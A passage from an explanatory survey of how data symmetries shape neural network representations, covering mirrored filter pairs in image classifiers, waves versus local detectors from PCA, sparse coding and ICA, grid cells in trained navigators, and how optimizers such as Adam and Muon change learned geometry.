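Shifting the months by one rotates the plane of their ring by 30 degrees, which mixes two coordinates. A layer followed by a ReLU cannot represent a symmetry this way, because rotating before the ReLU can give a different result from rotating after it. For example, suppose a layer has two units with activations (0, −1). Rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). Applying the ReLU first gives (0, 0), which the rotation leaves unchanged. Swapping the two units, by contrast, gives the same result before or after the ReLU.

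Bökman and Kahl use the fact that an invertible linear transformation that commutes with the ReLU for all activations can only permute the units and multiply each by a positive number. In an equivariant ReLU layer, a mirror reflection must therefore either leave a unit in place or swap it with another. If the unit stays in place, its filter is its own mirror image. If two units swap, their filters form a mirrored pair. Word embeddings have no ReLU, so their symmetries can act as rotations.

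This assumes that each layer is equivariant, but a network can be equivariant as a whole even if its layers aren't. For instance, a network that multiplies everything by zero at the end is invariant under any transformation, whatever its first layer does. Bökman and Kahl prove that if a two-layer network with square, invertible weight matrices is equivariant, its layers are too. They have no complete answer for deeper networks.

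Entezari and colleagues proposed that two networks trained on the same data usually differ only in the order of their units, meaning that we can reorder the units of one and then average the two networks' weights without losing accuracy. Bökman and Kahl conjecture that this also holds for a network and its mirror image, because training is equally likely to produce either one if mirrored images are equally common in the training data. Reordering the original network's units should then approximately turn it into its mirror image, so each filter should either be symmetric or have a mirrored twin.

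To test the conjecture, Bökman and Kahl mirrored every filter of a trained network and reordered the mirrored units to match the originals as closely as possible. They then averaged the two sets of weights and measured the relative loss of accuracy. They tested 18 to 24 networks of each kind, all with the VGG11 architecture and trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10). They also measured how much the output changes when the input image is mirrored.

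| Training | Accuracy | Change in output | Accuracy lost by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 87.9% | 0.410 | 5.0% |
| Mirrored photographs added | 90.1% | 0.282 | 4.0% |
| Also a late penalty on changes in output | 90.2% | 0.126 | 1.3% |
| Also the penalty from the start | 89.2% | 0.063 | 0.2% |
| Mirrored copies built into the architecture | 89.9% | about 0 | 0.1% |

Averaging a network with its mirror image always hurt performance less than averaging two separately trained networks. Adding mirrored photographs made only a small difference, perhaps because a collection of ordinary photographs is already nearly mirror-symmetric. The penalty in the training objective made a much larger difference. With it, nearly every filter in the first layer was either symmetric or had a mirrored copy.

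Larger networks trained on ImageNet gave less uniform results. For two ResNet50 networks trained with labels, averaging the network with its mirror image lowered accuracy by 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points, compared with the 20 points other researchers had reported for averaging two separate ResNet50s. Four networks trained without labels lost more accuracy, although their training rewards giving the same output for mirrored images. Three of these four changed their output less under mirroring than the networks trained with labels did, yet their layers matched their mirror images less well, so a nearly invariant output doesn't guarantee matching pairs of units inside the network. Part of the loss may also come from the reordering method, which sometimes mismatched units even in networks with mirrored copies built in.

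### Photographs have an upright direction

Rotated photographs are much less common than mirrored ones, because people and animals stand upright and photographers usually hold the camera level. But a patch of a few dozen pixels may contain an edge or a curve at almost any angle, while a whole dog's head usually appears upright, facing left or right. This would explain why InceptionV1 has rotated families in its early layers and mirrored pairs in its middle layers, where units respond to larger parts of the image.

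Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, measured equivariance in AlexNet, an older network trained on ImageNet, by comparing each layer's response to a transformed image with the transformed response to the original. After training, equivariance under left-right mirroring increased from layer to layer. It was lower for upside-down mirroring and lowest for quarter turns. The gap between the two kinds of mirroring was smaller in an untrained AlexNet, so training contributed to it. The gap between upside-down mirroring and quarter turns was already there without training, so it comes mostly from the test images. On random noise, which has no symmetry of its own, the trained network's equivariance was still slightly higher for left-right mirroring.

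They then tested whether the images or the labels cause this. They trained four networks of the same architecture on different combinations of images and labels, and measured how similarly the later layers responded to left and right views of three-dimensional objects such as faces. The network trained on animals and vehicles gave similar responses to opposite views. The network trained on photographs of house numbers did this much less, since most digits aren't symmetric. They trained the other two networks on identical images, in which half of the house numbers were mirrored. The network trained to classify a mirrored 7 as a 7 responded similarly to opposite views, but the network trained to put it in a separate category did not.

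The labels therefore determine whether the later layers distinguish left from right. But the task with separate categories for mirrored digits still has a mirror symmetry, because mirroring every image and swapping each digit's label with that of its mirrored category leaves the data unchanged. The argument from symmetric sets of solutions applies to both versions of the task, so both networks could contain mirrored pairs of features. The network with separate categories would only have to keep the two features in each pair distinct.

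The measurements do not show whether the network had mirrored pairs of filters. *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Motyka, 2022) distinguishes two ways a convolutional layer can be equivariant. Each filter can be symmetric, so that its own response map turns or flips with the image, or the layer can contain transformed copies of a filter, so that the response moves to a different unit. Farzmahdi and colleagues compared each unit's map with its own mirrored map, so their measure detects symmetric filters but misses mirrored pairs.

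### Shifted copies, by design and by training

Vision transformers cut the image into patches and, unlike convolutional networks, have no built-in rule that gives every detector shifted copies. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) compared 410 trained image classifiers and still found no significant difference between the two kinds, at equal accuracy, in how consistently they respond to shifts.

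Their measure asks how fast equivariance fails as a transformation begins. If $g_t$ shifts or rotates an image by a small amount *t*, the Lie derivative of a network *f* is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\, g_t^{-1} f(g_t x)\Big|_{t=0},$$

which is zero if *f* is equivariant. For a classifier whose output should not change at all, it is simply the rate at which the output changes as the image starts to move. Gruver and colleagues squared it and averaged it over images. More accurate models had smaller errors, for shifts as well as for rotations and shears.

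Convolutional networks are not exactly shift equivariant because images are made of pixels. On a row of eight pixels, a cosine wave with seven cycles has the same values as one with a single cycle. If the seven-cycle wave moves slightly to the right, the samples look like a single-cycle wave moving to the left. This is aliasing, and it occurs whenever a layer produces detail too fine for its grid. Layers that reduce the resolution cause it, and so do nonlinearities such as the ReLU, which create sharp corners in a smooth signal. Convolutional networks and vision transformers have nonlinearities, so aliasing occurs in both.

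Gruver and colleagues found that a filter designed to reduce aliasing improved equivariance less than a larger model, more training data or a better training recipe did. Some of the better recipes had no obvious connection to equivariance. A vision transformer trained first on ordinary images and then on rotated digits had an error rate of 1.14% on the digits, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for specially designed equivariant networks. So training can partly replace a built-in symmetry, at least for images like those in training. Both kinds of network were less equivariant on medical images, as the two-pixel network was on a picture that was not in its training data.

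Motyka's results for the inner layers look different. Smaller networks learned more shift-equivariant features than larger ones, and accuracy correlated mainly with the equivariance of the final layer. Penalising changes in the output did not make the early and middle layers more equivariant, whereas the penalty in Bökman and Kahl's experiment brought the whole network closer to its mirror image. Motyka compared response maps layer by layer, whereas Gruver and colleagues looked mainly at the output and Bökman and Kahl tested how well the weights matched. The agreement between vision transformers and convolutional networks also concerns outputs, so it does not show whether a transformer contains families of units. Of the networks that Farzmahdi and colleagues tested, only a vision transformer did not show the mirror-symmetric response to opposite views.

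### Families that single units hide

Searching for families one unit at a time can miss members, because networks often store a feature in a combination of units. Gorton used a sparse autoencoder to find many additional curve detectors in InceptionV1. Some of the members missing from the families that Olah and colleagues found may therefore exist as combinations of units.

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) presents a method for finding families of features that are rotated or mirrored copies of one another. A group crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes a network's activations for one image and predicts the activations for 32 versions of it (16 rotations, each with and without mirroring). Each feature it learns is therefore a list of 32 vectors, which describe how the network responds as the pattern is rotated and mirrored. Rotating or mirroring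 the pattern rearranges the list, so two features belong to the same family if one of these rearrangements makes the first list resemble the second.

In the InceptionV1 layer that contains the curve detectors, this method grouped the features into clusters that largely match the families researchers had identified by hand. An ordinary sparse autoencoder separated the families less clearly. The lists also show each feature's own symmetry, since a curve feature's list repeats only after a 360-degree rotation and a line feature's repeats after 180 degrees. The researcher must choose the group of transformations in advance, so the method can't discover a symmetry outside that group. The evidence is a map of clusters for one layer of one network.

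Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether one matrix can describe how rotating an image changes all of a network's activations. They trained two small networks to compress and reconstruct synthetic images containing four simple shapes. They then fitted a single matrix *M* to predict how the 256 activations in the middle layer change when the image rotates by 90 degrees, using $M^2$ for 180 degrees and $M^3$ for 270. The matrix explained 98.7% of the variance, while assuming no change explained 5% in one network and 49% in the other.

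*M* plays the same role as the rotation *R* that takes each month to the next. A good fit does not by itself show that the network has families, because a matrix that swaps units between family members and one that mixes many units together would both fit this result. Erdogan and Lucic used *M* to build an autoencoder that stores a shape once and then applies the turn, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a separate feature for each orientation. Its reconstructions made it easier to read out which shapes an image contained and where, but it was worse than ordinary autoencoders at combining sparse features with accurate reconstruction. They have not yet tried it on large networks or natural photographs, where turned images are rare and a single matrix may fit less well.

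## Why does translation symmetry give waves in one network and local detectors in another?

The months' translation symmetry produced waves, while the symmetries of photographs produced separate units with copies of one detector. But both outcomes can come from the same data. In small patches cut at random from many photographs, two pixels a given distance apart are about as similar on the left of the patch as on the right. PCA on such patches gives waves that fill the whole patch, while other methods give small edge detectors.

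### Waves and edges from the same photographs

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field computed the 64 principal components of 8-by-8-pixel patches of natural scenes. None was confined to one part of the patch, as we would expect, because the table of correlations between pixels is nearly circulant, like the months' table. When they scrambled the phases of the photographs, which shifts each wave in a picture by a random amount and destroys every edge, the principal components looked identical.

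They then trained a model with a different objective. It describes each patch as a weighted sum of patterns, $I = \sum_i a_i\phi_i$, and adjusts the patterns and the weights to minimise

$$\sum_{x,y}\Bigl[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Bigr]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S(a_i/\sigma).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, where *S* is a function such as $|x|$ or $\log(1+x^2)$. This penalty is smaller when a few patterns are used strongly than when many are used weakly. The method is called sparse coding, and it is a precursor of the sparse autoencoders used to find the rings of weekdays.

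Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. The vast majority of the patterns became small stripes at different places, angles and scales. Simple cells, a type of neuron in the first visual area of the mammalian brain, respond to similar patterns. The match was good but not exact. For example, the learned patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells.

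Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, also obtained edge detectors, but with independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent of one another as possible. Its objective has no sparsity penalty, but the outputs were sparser than those of PCA filters.

They also compared ICA with zero-phase whitening, which makes the outputs uncorrelated while changing the picture as little as possible. Like PCA, zero-phase whitening uses only pairwise correlations. It cannot produce edge detectors, but its filters are not waves either. They are shifted copies of one small spot with an opposite surround, so pairwise correlations do not always lead to waves. PCA gives waves because it also requires the filters to be at right angles to one another and ranks them by variance.

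### What pairwise correlations leave out

Suppose that a row of pixels is a sum of waves, $I(x) = \sum_k A_k\cos(kx + \varphi_k)$. If we multiply every pixel by the pixel *s* places further on and average over the whole row, we get

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k A_k^2\cos(ks).$$

The pairwise correlations do not depend on the phases $\varphi_k$. An edge occurs where the phases align many waves so that they rise together. Changing the phases can therefore remove the edges without changing the pairwise correlations.

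In a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), Olshausen and Field demonstrated the loss on a black-and-white picture of squiggly lines. They measured how often each combination of values occurred in pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, then flipped the pixels of another picture until its pairs had the same statistics. The resulting picture had no lines, but lines appeared when they matched the statistics of 3 by 3 pixel blocks instead.

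A ring of four pixels is enough to show how much freedom the symmetry leaves. Consider two collections of pictures:

- In the first, one pixel is +1 or −1 and the other three are 0.
- In the second, each picture is one of the four Fourier modes, with a plus or minus sign: $(1,1,1,1)/2$, $(1,-1,1,-1)/2$, $(1,0,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ or $(0,1,0,-1)/\sqrt2$.

Each collection has eight equally common pictures. Shifting every picture by one pixel gives back the same collection, so both have exact translation symmetry. They also have the same table of pairwise correlations, with 1/4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so no method that uses only this table can distinguish them. PCA has no preferred directions in either.

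Sparse coding does tell them apart. With $S(x) = |x|$, the average penalty per picture is:

| | Pixels as patterns | Waves as patterns |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel lit | 1 | 1.71 |
| One wave present | 1.71 | 1 |

The best patterns are pixels for the first collection and waves for the second. Olshausen and Field ran a larger version of this test on pictures made of sparse pixels, sparse waves or sparse oriented stripes, and the model recovered the patterns used to make them each time.

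The set of learned patterns therefore has translation symmetry, whether the patterns are waves or local detectors. As with the months, shifting a wave only mixes its sine and cosine, so those two patterns are enough to keep the symmetry. Shifting a local detector gives a different detector, so the set must contain a copy for every position.

### Local detectors without a sparsity penalty

Image classifiers also develop local detectors, although their training objective does not explicitly reward sparsity or independence. Most of their architectures already limit each unit to a small window. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, removed this limit by training fully connected networks, in which every hidden unit has a weight for every pixel and no two units share weights.

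Their pictures were artificial, with 28 by 28 pixels. To make one, they drew a random Gaussian picture *z* whose correlations depended only on the distance between pixels, then transformed each pixel separately:

$$x_{ij} = \frac{\psi(g\,z_{ij})}{Z(g)}.$$

Here $\psi$ is a function that levels off at both ends, and $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1. If the gain *g* is small, the picture stays nearly Gaussian and looks blurry. A large gain pushes most pixels to one of two values, which creates sharp edges. The task was to distinguish pictures with short-range correlations from pictures whose correlations extended twice as far.

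A network with 100 hidden units classified more than 98% of the pictures correctly. A unit's incoming weights also form a picture, called its receptive field. About half the units had receptive fields confined to one small region, and these units detected the long-range pictures. The other half had receptive fields made of a few fast waves that filled the picture.

Ingrosso and Goldt measured how local a receptive field is by the inverse participation ratio,

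$$\text{IPR}(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\bigl(\sum_i w_i^2\bigr)^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if only one weight is nonzero, and about 0.002 for a plane wave over all 784 pixels. During training, it rose for the first group of units and stayed near zero for the second.

The control used Gaussian pictures with exactly the same covariance as the originals, so both sets have the same translation symmetry and pairwise correlations. The network was only slightly less accurate on the Gaussian pictures, but no unit became local. All the receptive fields were combinations of a few waves.

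In a one-dimensional version with 301 hidden units, the local receptive fields covered the whole input and looked like copies of a single filter at different positions. They also resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. Training on the data had given the network something like the structure that engineers build into convolutional networks.

But this took ten million training examples for inputs of 100 pixels. Ingrosso and Goldt acknowledge that earlier attempts to get convolutional structure from fully connected networks trained to classify real images had failed without special regularisation. Their result shows that this structure can emerge with suitable data, but not how often it does with photographs.

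### How the weights become local

To see the mechanism, they simplified the network to one unit and expanded its response up to the third power. With very small training steps, its weight vector *w* then follows

$$\dot w = \frac12\sum_{\mu}\Bigl[(c_2^\mu + c_4 q^\mu)\,C^\mu w + c_4\,\Delta T^\mu w^{\otimes 3}\Bigr],$$

where $\mu$ runs over the two classes of picture, $C^\mu$ is the covariance, $q^\mu$ is the variance of the unit's input, and $c_2^\mu$ and $c_4$ are numbers. The table $\Delta T^\mu$ is the fourth-order cumulant, which measures how groups of four pixels vary together beyond what the pairs imply. It is zero for Gaussian pictures.

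The first term only rescales the waves in *w*, because the covariances are circulant. When training settles, each wave must either have disappeared or satisfy a balance condition that only a few waves can satisfy at once, so *w* is a combination of a few waves.

The second term lets the waves interact. If the pixels were independent, it would push each weight in proportion to the cube of that weight. A weight twice as large would get a push eight times as strong, so if the push has the right sign, the largest weights outgrow the rest. But neighbouring pixels are correlated, so whole neighbourhoods of weights grow together. When Ingrosso and Goldt deleted the second term, the weights stayed spread out at every gain.

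This also explains why the network's error was the same on the original pictures and the Gaussian controls early in training, and why the errors separated when the receptive fields began to localise. The units must be nonlinear for this to happen, because the training of a purely linear network depends only on the averages and covariances of the data.

### Which non-Gaussian pictures work

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) found in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* that non-Gaussian data isn't enough to produce local detectors. Whether training pushes toward or away from them depends on the excess kurtosis of the pixel values, which is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, −2 for pixels that are always +1 or −1, and positive if most values are small and a few are extreme.

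They studied a single ReLU unit on a one-dimensional version of the task and derived an equation for early training. In this equation, a function they call the amplifier determines the shape of the weights. When the excess kurtosis is clearly negative, the amplifier grows faster than linearly, and large weights outgrow small ones. When it is clearly positive, large weights grow more slowly and the result is a wave. In simulations with two families of artificial data and 30 random starts each, the participation ratio was close to 1 for negative excess kurtosis and close to 0 for positive. For pixels of ±1, the equation also predicted exactly where the peak of the receptive field formed in 26 of 28 runs.

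They also proved that elliptical distributions, a large class of non-Gaussian data, lead to waves in this model except for some special covariances. One example is a Gaussian picture with every pixel multiplied by the same random contrast. Its values can be far from Gaussian, but the extreme values aren't concentrated in any particular place because the contrast is the same everywhere. In simulations with such data, the weights matched a sine wave to within 10%.

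ICA learned local filters on data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, where, according to the theory, the ReLU unit would learn a wave. ICA's objective rewards any departure from a Gaussian, whereas what the classifier learns depends on the direction of the departure. The same symmetric data can therefore give local detectors under one objective and waves under another, even when both objectives depend on higher-order structure.

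This account does not fully explain real image networks. When Lufkin and colleagues trained both layers of a network with ten hidden units, some receptive fields stayed spread out even on data with negative excess kurtosis. None of the receptive fields preferred an orientation the way edge detectors do. They also did not train on photographs.

### Waves across the floor of a room

Position in a room has translation symmetry in two dimensions, and neuroscientists have found both kinds of code for it in mammal brains. A place cell fires when the animal is at one or a few particular spots. A grid cell fires at many spots that form a triangular lattice over the whole floor.

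In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016) simulated an animal wandering in a square box whose opposite edges were joined. Its position determined the activity of 625 artificial place cells, each with a Gaussian response centered on its own spot. A single output unit learned weights from these cells by a rule known to converge to the first principal component.

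As with the months, only the separation between two place cells' spots matters, so the principal components are waves across the floor. The four largest eigenvalues were tied, two for each axis of the box. The output unit's pattern combined the four corresponding waves and looked roughly like a square lattice.

Dordek and colleagues then required all the weights to be non-negative, since most connections from place cells to the region with grid cells are excitatory. The pattern became hexagonal. Over about 1,500 simulations, a score for hexagonal structure averaged 1.07 with the constraint and 0.30 without it. Computing the constrained principal component directly showed the same difference.

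In a large room all directions are equivalent, so waves of the same wavelength have the same eigenvalue whatever their direction, and PCA gives no reason to prefer one direction over another. The sign matters because, when the negative parts of a pattern made of waves of the favoured wavelength are set to zero, only part of the resulting pattern's squared length lies along those waves. The rest lies in a flat background and other waves, which contribute less variance.

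- For a single wave, which gives stripes, the share is exactly one half, because the troughs have the same shape as the crests.
- For two waves at right angles, which give a square lattice, it is also one half.
- Three waves with 60 degrees between their stripes give a hexagonal lattice. Their sum rises to 3 at the peaks and never falls below −1.5. Removing these shallow troughs costs less, and the share is about 0.64.

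The hexagonal pattern therefore captures over a quarter more variance from the favoured waves than the other two patterns do with weights of the same total size.

The non-negativity constraint produced hexagons only when the input had a mean of zero in space or time. Simple Gaussian bumps produced a flat pattern instead. A flat pattern has no negative values, so the constraint allows it, and with Gaussian bumps it also has the largest eigenvalue. Dordek and colleagues got hexagons by giving each bump a negative surround or by using the change in each cell's activity over time.

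Sparsity leads to local detectors for views of a room, as it does for photographs. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, trained a model on the visual input of a simulated animal to produce outputs that change slowly. The model learned a grid-like code spread over many units, which sparse coding then turned into local place fields.

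### The dispute over trained navigators

Other work trained recurrent networks on path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own velocity. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues) and other papers reported that networks trained this way develop grid cells. This result does not by itself show that grid cells exist because the brain needs to path integrate.

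Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, optimizers and training targets. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one unit with a grid-like pattern. The target mattered most. Networks trained to output coordinates or Gaussian bumps did not develop grids. Grids appeared when the target was a bump with a very particular kind of negative surround.

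They also found that several papers described this target as a difference of two Gaussians with equal peak heights, while the code used a difference of softmaxes, which scales each bump to add up to 1. Networks trained on the target described in the text did not develop grids. The reason is similar to Dordek and colleagues' condition on the mean. If the surround is twice as wide as the centre and the peak heights are equal, the surround has a larger total than the centre, and the target's flat component is about ten times as strong as its strongest wave. If the totals are equal, the flat component is exactly zero, and a wave of a definite length dominates.

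Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that one has to read these results in the context of their earlier theory. That theory, set out more fully in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, requires non-negative firing rates and targets with a centre and a surround. On this view, the theory predicts most of the failures, since coordinates and plain Gaussian bumps do not meet its conditions.

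This only partly answers the charge of fragility. Schaeffer and colleagues had also trained networks on differences of Gaussians within the range where they read the theory as predicting grids. In their densest search of that range, one run out of 1,086 scored above the networks trained on the softmax version, and two runs with the same settings but different random seeds did not. They also object that real place cells have no negative surround and vary in the size and number of their fields. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), they repeated that networks trained to path integrate almost never develop grids unless researchers insert them by other means.

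The evidence on path integration supports Schaeffer and colleagues, since most of their networks path integrated without grids, and Dordek and colleagues got hexagons without path integration. The pattern-forming theory still explains why hexagons appear when its conditions hold, and these are largely the conditions that Dordek and colleagues identified. The dispute is mostly over whether those conditions describe the brain.

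The two sides interpret the same fact about grid spacing differently. Dordek and colleagues found that the spacing is about 7.5 times the width of a place field and offered this as a prediction for experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the width of the target sets the spacing, and concluded that the networks predict nothing about it because the programmer picks the width. Both findings follow if the kernel selects the wavelength. The brain has at least five separate grid spacings, which neither model reproduces. Dordek and colleagues found two, and most of the networks in the sweep had one.

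For positions in a room, translation symmetry produces the waves, the kernel sets their wavelength, and the sign constraint determines how they combine. For photographs, the symmetry requires either shifted copies of a filter or complete pairs of waves, and the objective determines which. Phase-scrambled photographs give the same waves as real ones, and whitening gives local filters from pairwise correlations alone. We therefore can't infer much about the data from either kind of unit without knowing the objective.

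## How can networks with the same data symmetry end up with different geometry?

Changing the training objective can turn waves into local detectors even when the data and their symmetry stay the same. Networks trained on the same data with the same objective can also differ. The number of dimensions in the representation limits how many waves fit. If several solutions fit the data equally well, the architecture, the random starting weights and the optimizer influence which one training reaches. Some optimizers depend on the choice of coordinate axes for the weights, although that choice doesn't affect the score.

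Symmetric data can have several equally good embeddings, as the four seasons show. A two-dimensional embedding keeps their constant wave and only one direction of their ring, and every direction fits equally well because the ring's sine and cosine have equal eigenvalues. One training run may put winter and summer at opposite ends of a line with spring and autumn together in the middle. Another may put winter with spring at one end and summer with autumn at the other. Neither arrangement has the calendar's symmetry, although the set of all best arrangements does.

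### Rotating the factors

Singh showed that when a model depends on two matrices $U$ and $V$ only through their product $UV^\top$, applying the same rotation to both starting matrices doesn't change the product that gradient descent or Muon reaches, but it generally changes the product that Adam reaches. Muon's step is its averaged gradient with all nonzero singular values set to one.

We can see the difference with two coordinates. Let *U* and *V* both be the row (1, 0), so their product is 1, and let the loss be half the square of the product. The gradient for each factor is then also (1, 0). Now rotate both factors by 45 degrees to (0.707, 0.707). The product is still 1, and the gradient is (0.707, 0.707). With a step size of 0.1, one step gives:

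| | Factors from (1, 0) | Product | Factors from (0.707, 0.707) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.9, 0) | 0.81 | (0.636, 0.636) | 0.81 |
| Muon | (0.9, 0) | 0.81 | (0.636, 0.636) | 0.81 |
| Adam | (0.9, 0) | 0.81 | (0.607, 0.607) | 0.74 |

Adam's first step changes every entry with a nonzero gradient by about 0.1, however small the gradient. After the rotation, two entries move instead of one, so the total step is longer.

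Singh also shows that an update rule using only the current gradient *G* respects the rotation exactly when its update has the form $H(GG^\top)\,G$, where the matrix *H* depends only on the Gram matrix $GG^\top$.

In the example, the loss is lowest when the product is zero, and every optimizer can reach that minimum. The path an optimizer takes affects the final product only if several products fit the data equally well.

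### Recovering a matrix from too few measurements

Singh's main experiment creates that situation. The target is a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3, so three patterns are enough to build it. The network receives 462 random weighted sums of the matrix's 1,600 entries, so infinitely many matrices match them all. Singh trained factors *U* and *V* from very small random weights with nine optimizers, using three random seeds for each, until the training error was almost zero. The recovery error is the distance between the solution and the true matrix, divided by the true matrix's size. The effective rank is a smoothed count of the patterns in the solution.

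| Optimizer | Respects the rotation | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.00 | 3.0 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.13 | 4.5 |
| Scalar-Adam | yes | 0.20 | 5.4 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.29 | 7.0 |
| Lion | no | 0.42 | 10.6 |
| Signum | no | 0.45 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.53 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.54 | 10.7 |
| Adam | no | 0.57 | 14.4 |

Scalar-Adam is a version of Adam that uses one scale for all entries. The worst run among the first four optimizers had an error of 0.313, and the best run among the other five had 0.337. That gap is narrow, and Singh picked each optimizer's learning rate by its recovery error. Adam's result does not depend on this choice, since its error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at five learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.03.

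The rotation explains only part of Adam's error. Singh built a variant that shares one scale along each row of a factor, which restores the symmetry but still lets step sizes differ between rows. Its error of 0.46 closes about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. Singh attributes the rest to the unequal step sizes. Gradient descent from a small initialization learns strong patterns first, whereas Adam takes large steps on weak coordinates, which makes that order less pronounced.

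Respecting the rotation does not guarantee a good result either. One rule that respects it reached an error of 0.61, worse than Adam, and Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of the five matrix sizes Singh tried. Signum, which does not respect the rotation, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate decayed over a long enough run.

### Do the leading waves still win?

The derivation of the months' ring assumes that training finds the table's leading eigenvectors. This holds in the simplified word2vec model because the objective specifies every entry of $M^\star$, and squared-error factorisations of this kind are known to have no local minima other than the best solutions. Any optimizer that settles into a minimum therefore finds the leading eigenvectors. Singh's sensing task is different because the 462 measurements leave most of the matrix undetermined.

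The optimizer can still matter if training stops early. Singh proves this for a model with one strong and one weak pattern. From a small initialization, gradient descent learns them one after the other, as in the simplified word2vec model. An idealised version of Muon increases both amplitudes at the same rate, so the weak pattern reaches its smaller final amplitude first.

For the seasons, ignoring the tiny starting weights, the alternating wave's amplitude has to reach $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.45$ and the ring's $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.89$. If training stops when all amplitudes are 0.4, the waves are equally strong and the seasons form a regular tetrahedron, with no calendar order. If gradient descent is stopped early, they form a nearly flat square. Both optimizers reach the same saddle shape if they run to the end.

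The optimizer may also affect how round the ring is, because word2vec's objective alone allows an ellipse if the centre and neighbour vectors are out of balance. Singh measured this imbalance as the size of $U^\top U - V^\top V$, which at the end of the sensing runs was 0.06 for gradient descent, 1.65 for Muon and 5.37 for Adam. A word2vec model trained with Adam might therefore arrange the months in an oval even if its inner products fit the text as well as those of a model with a round ring.

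Nobody has run Singh's test on months or maps. Developers usually train language models with variants of Adam, and rings of months still appear, so Adam doesn't generally prevent them. But Adam could change the sizes of the ripples, much as switching from AdamW to Muon changed how well a probe could read a number's last digit.

### Two copies of one transformer

The same freedom exists inside a transformer. An attention head computes how much to copy from each position by comparing a query vector with key vectors, and the comparison depends on the two weight matrices only through $W_Q^\top W_K$. Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two copies in each pair initially computed the same function, but one had its query and key weights rotated. Both were then trained on the same data in the same order.

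After the first step with Adam, the copies' outputs differed by about 10,000 times as much as when Singh added only a tiny perturbation to the weights. By the end of training, the difference between their products $W_Q^\top W_K$ was 56% of the size of the matrices themselves. Copies trained with plain gradient descent or scalar-Adam differed only by rounding error. Muon's copies drifted apart later in training, but no more than its perturbed copies did.

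The two Adam copies performed similarly. Their validation accuracies differed by at most 0.23 percentage points, and their validation losses in a test on text were 1.579 and 1.585. The small addition models were also only about 40% accurate on unseen sums, so they had not fully learned modular addition. Singh compared weights and outputs, not the arrangement of the representations. The 56% therefore shows that Adam's dependence on axes affects a transformer's internal matrices, but it does not show whether the circles for numbers changed shape.

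### Muon's flatter spectra

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two optimizers on ImageNet classifiers and on GPT-style language models with 124 million and 354 million parameters. They computed the singular values of the activation matrix at each layer, which describe how the variation is divided among directions. Activations in the Muon-trained models had a higher effective rank than those in the Adam-trained models and had less of their variation in the top few directions. The Muon-trained models also did better on corrupted inputs and when adapted to new tasks.

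*How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Stupariu and Manolache, 2026) compares the optimizers Adam and Muon in networks with built-in symmetries. One of these networks, EGNN, is equivariant under rotations, reflections and shifts in three-dimensional space. Its accuracy at recognising objects from point clouds was 76.9% with Adam and 82.1% with Muon, and the effective rank at its last layer was about twice as high with Muon. The data, the architecture and its exact symmetry were the same in both cases. The symmetry constrained how the representation transforms when the object turns, but not how the network divided variation among the directions available to it. Stupariu and Manolache do not claim that the higher rank caused the better accuracy.

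These results differ from Singh's table, in which Muon has the lowest rank, because the data differ. Singh's target had exactly three patterns, and Muon stops growing a pattern once it has fit that pattern. On hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each pixel and contain many weak patterns, Singh found that Muon's solutions had effective ranks of up to 36. In a version of the sensing task with an added weak remainder, Muon recovered the target better than gradient descent when the remainder made up less than about 4% of the target's energy, and worse when it made up more.

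Word statistics also have many weak patterns. Muon might therefore give the months larger ripples relative to their main ring, at least before training converges. This would be easy to test by training the same small language model with both optimizers and comparing the ring radii.

### Adding on a circle

Architecture can affect geometry even when the symmetry of the task is exact, as in small networks trained on modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. The number embeddings usually formed several circles, each with its own step size. Zhong and colleagues argued that networks with the same circles could add in two different ways.

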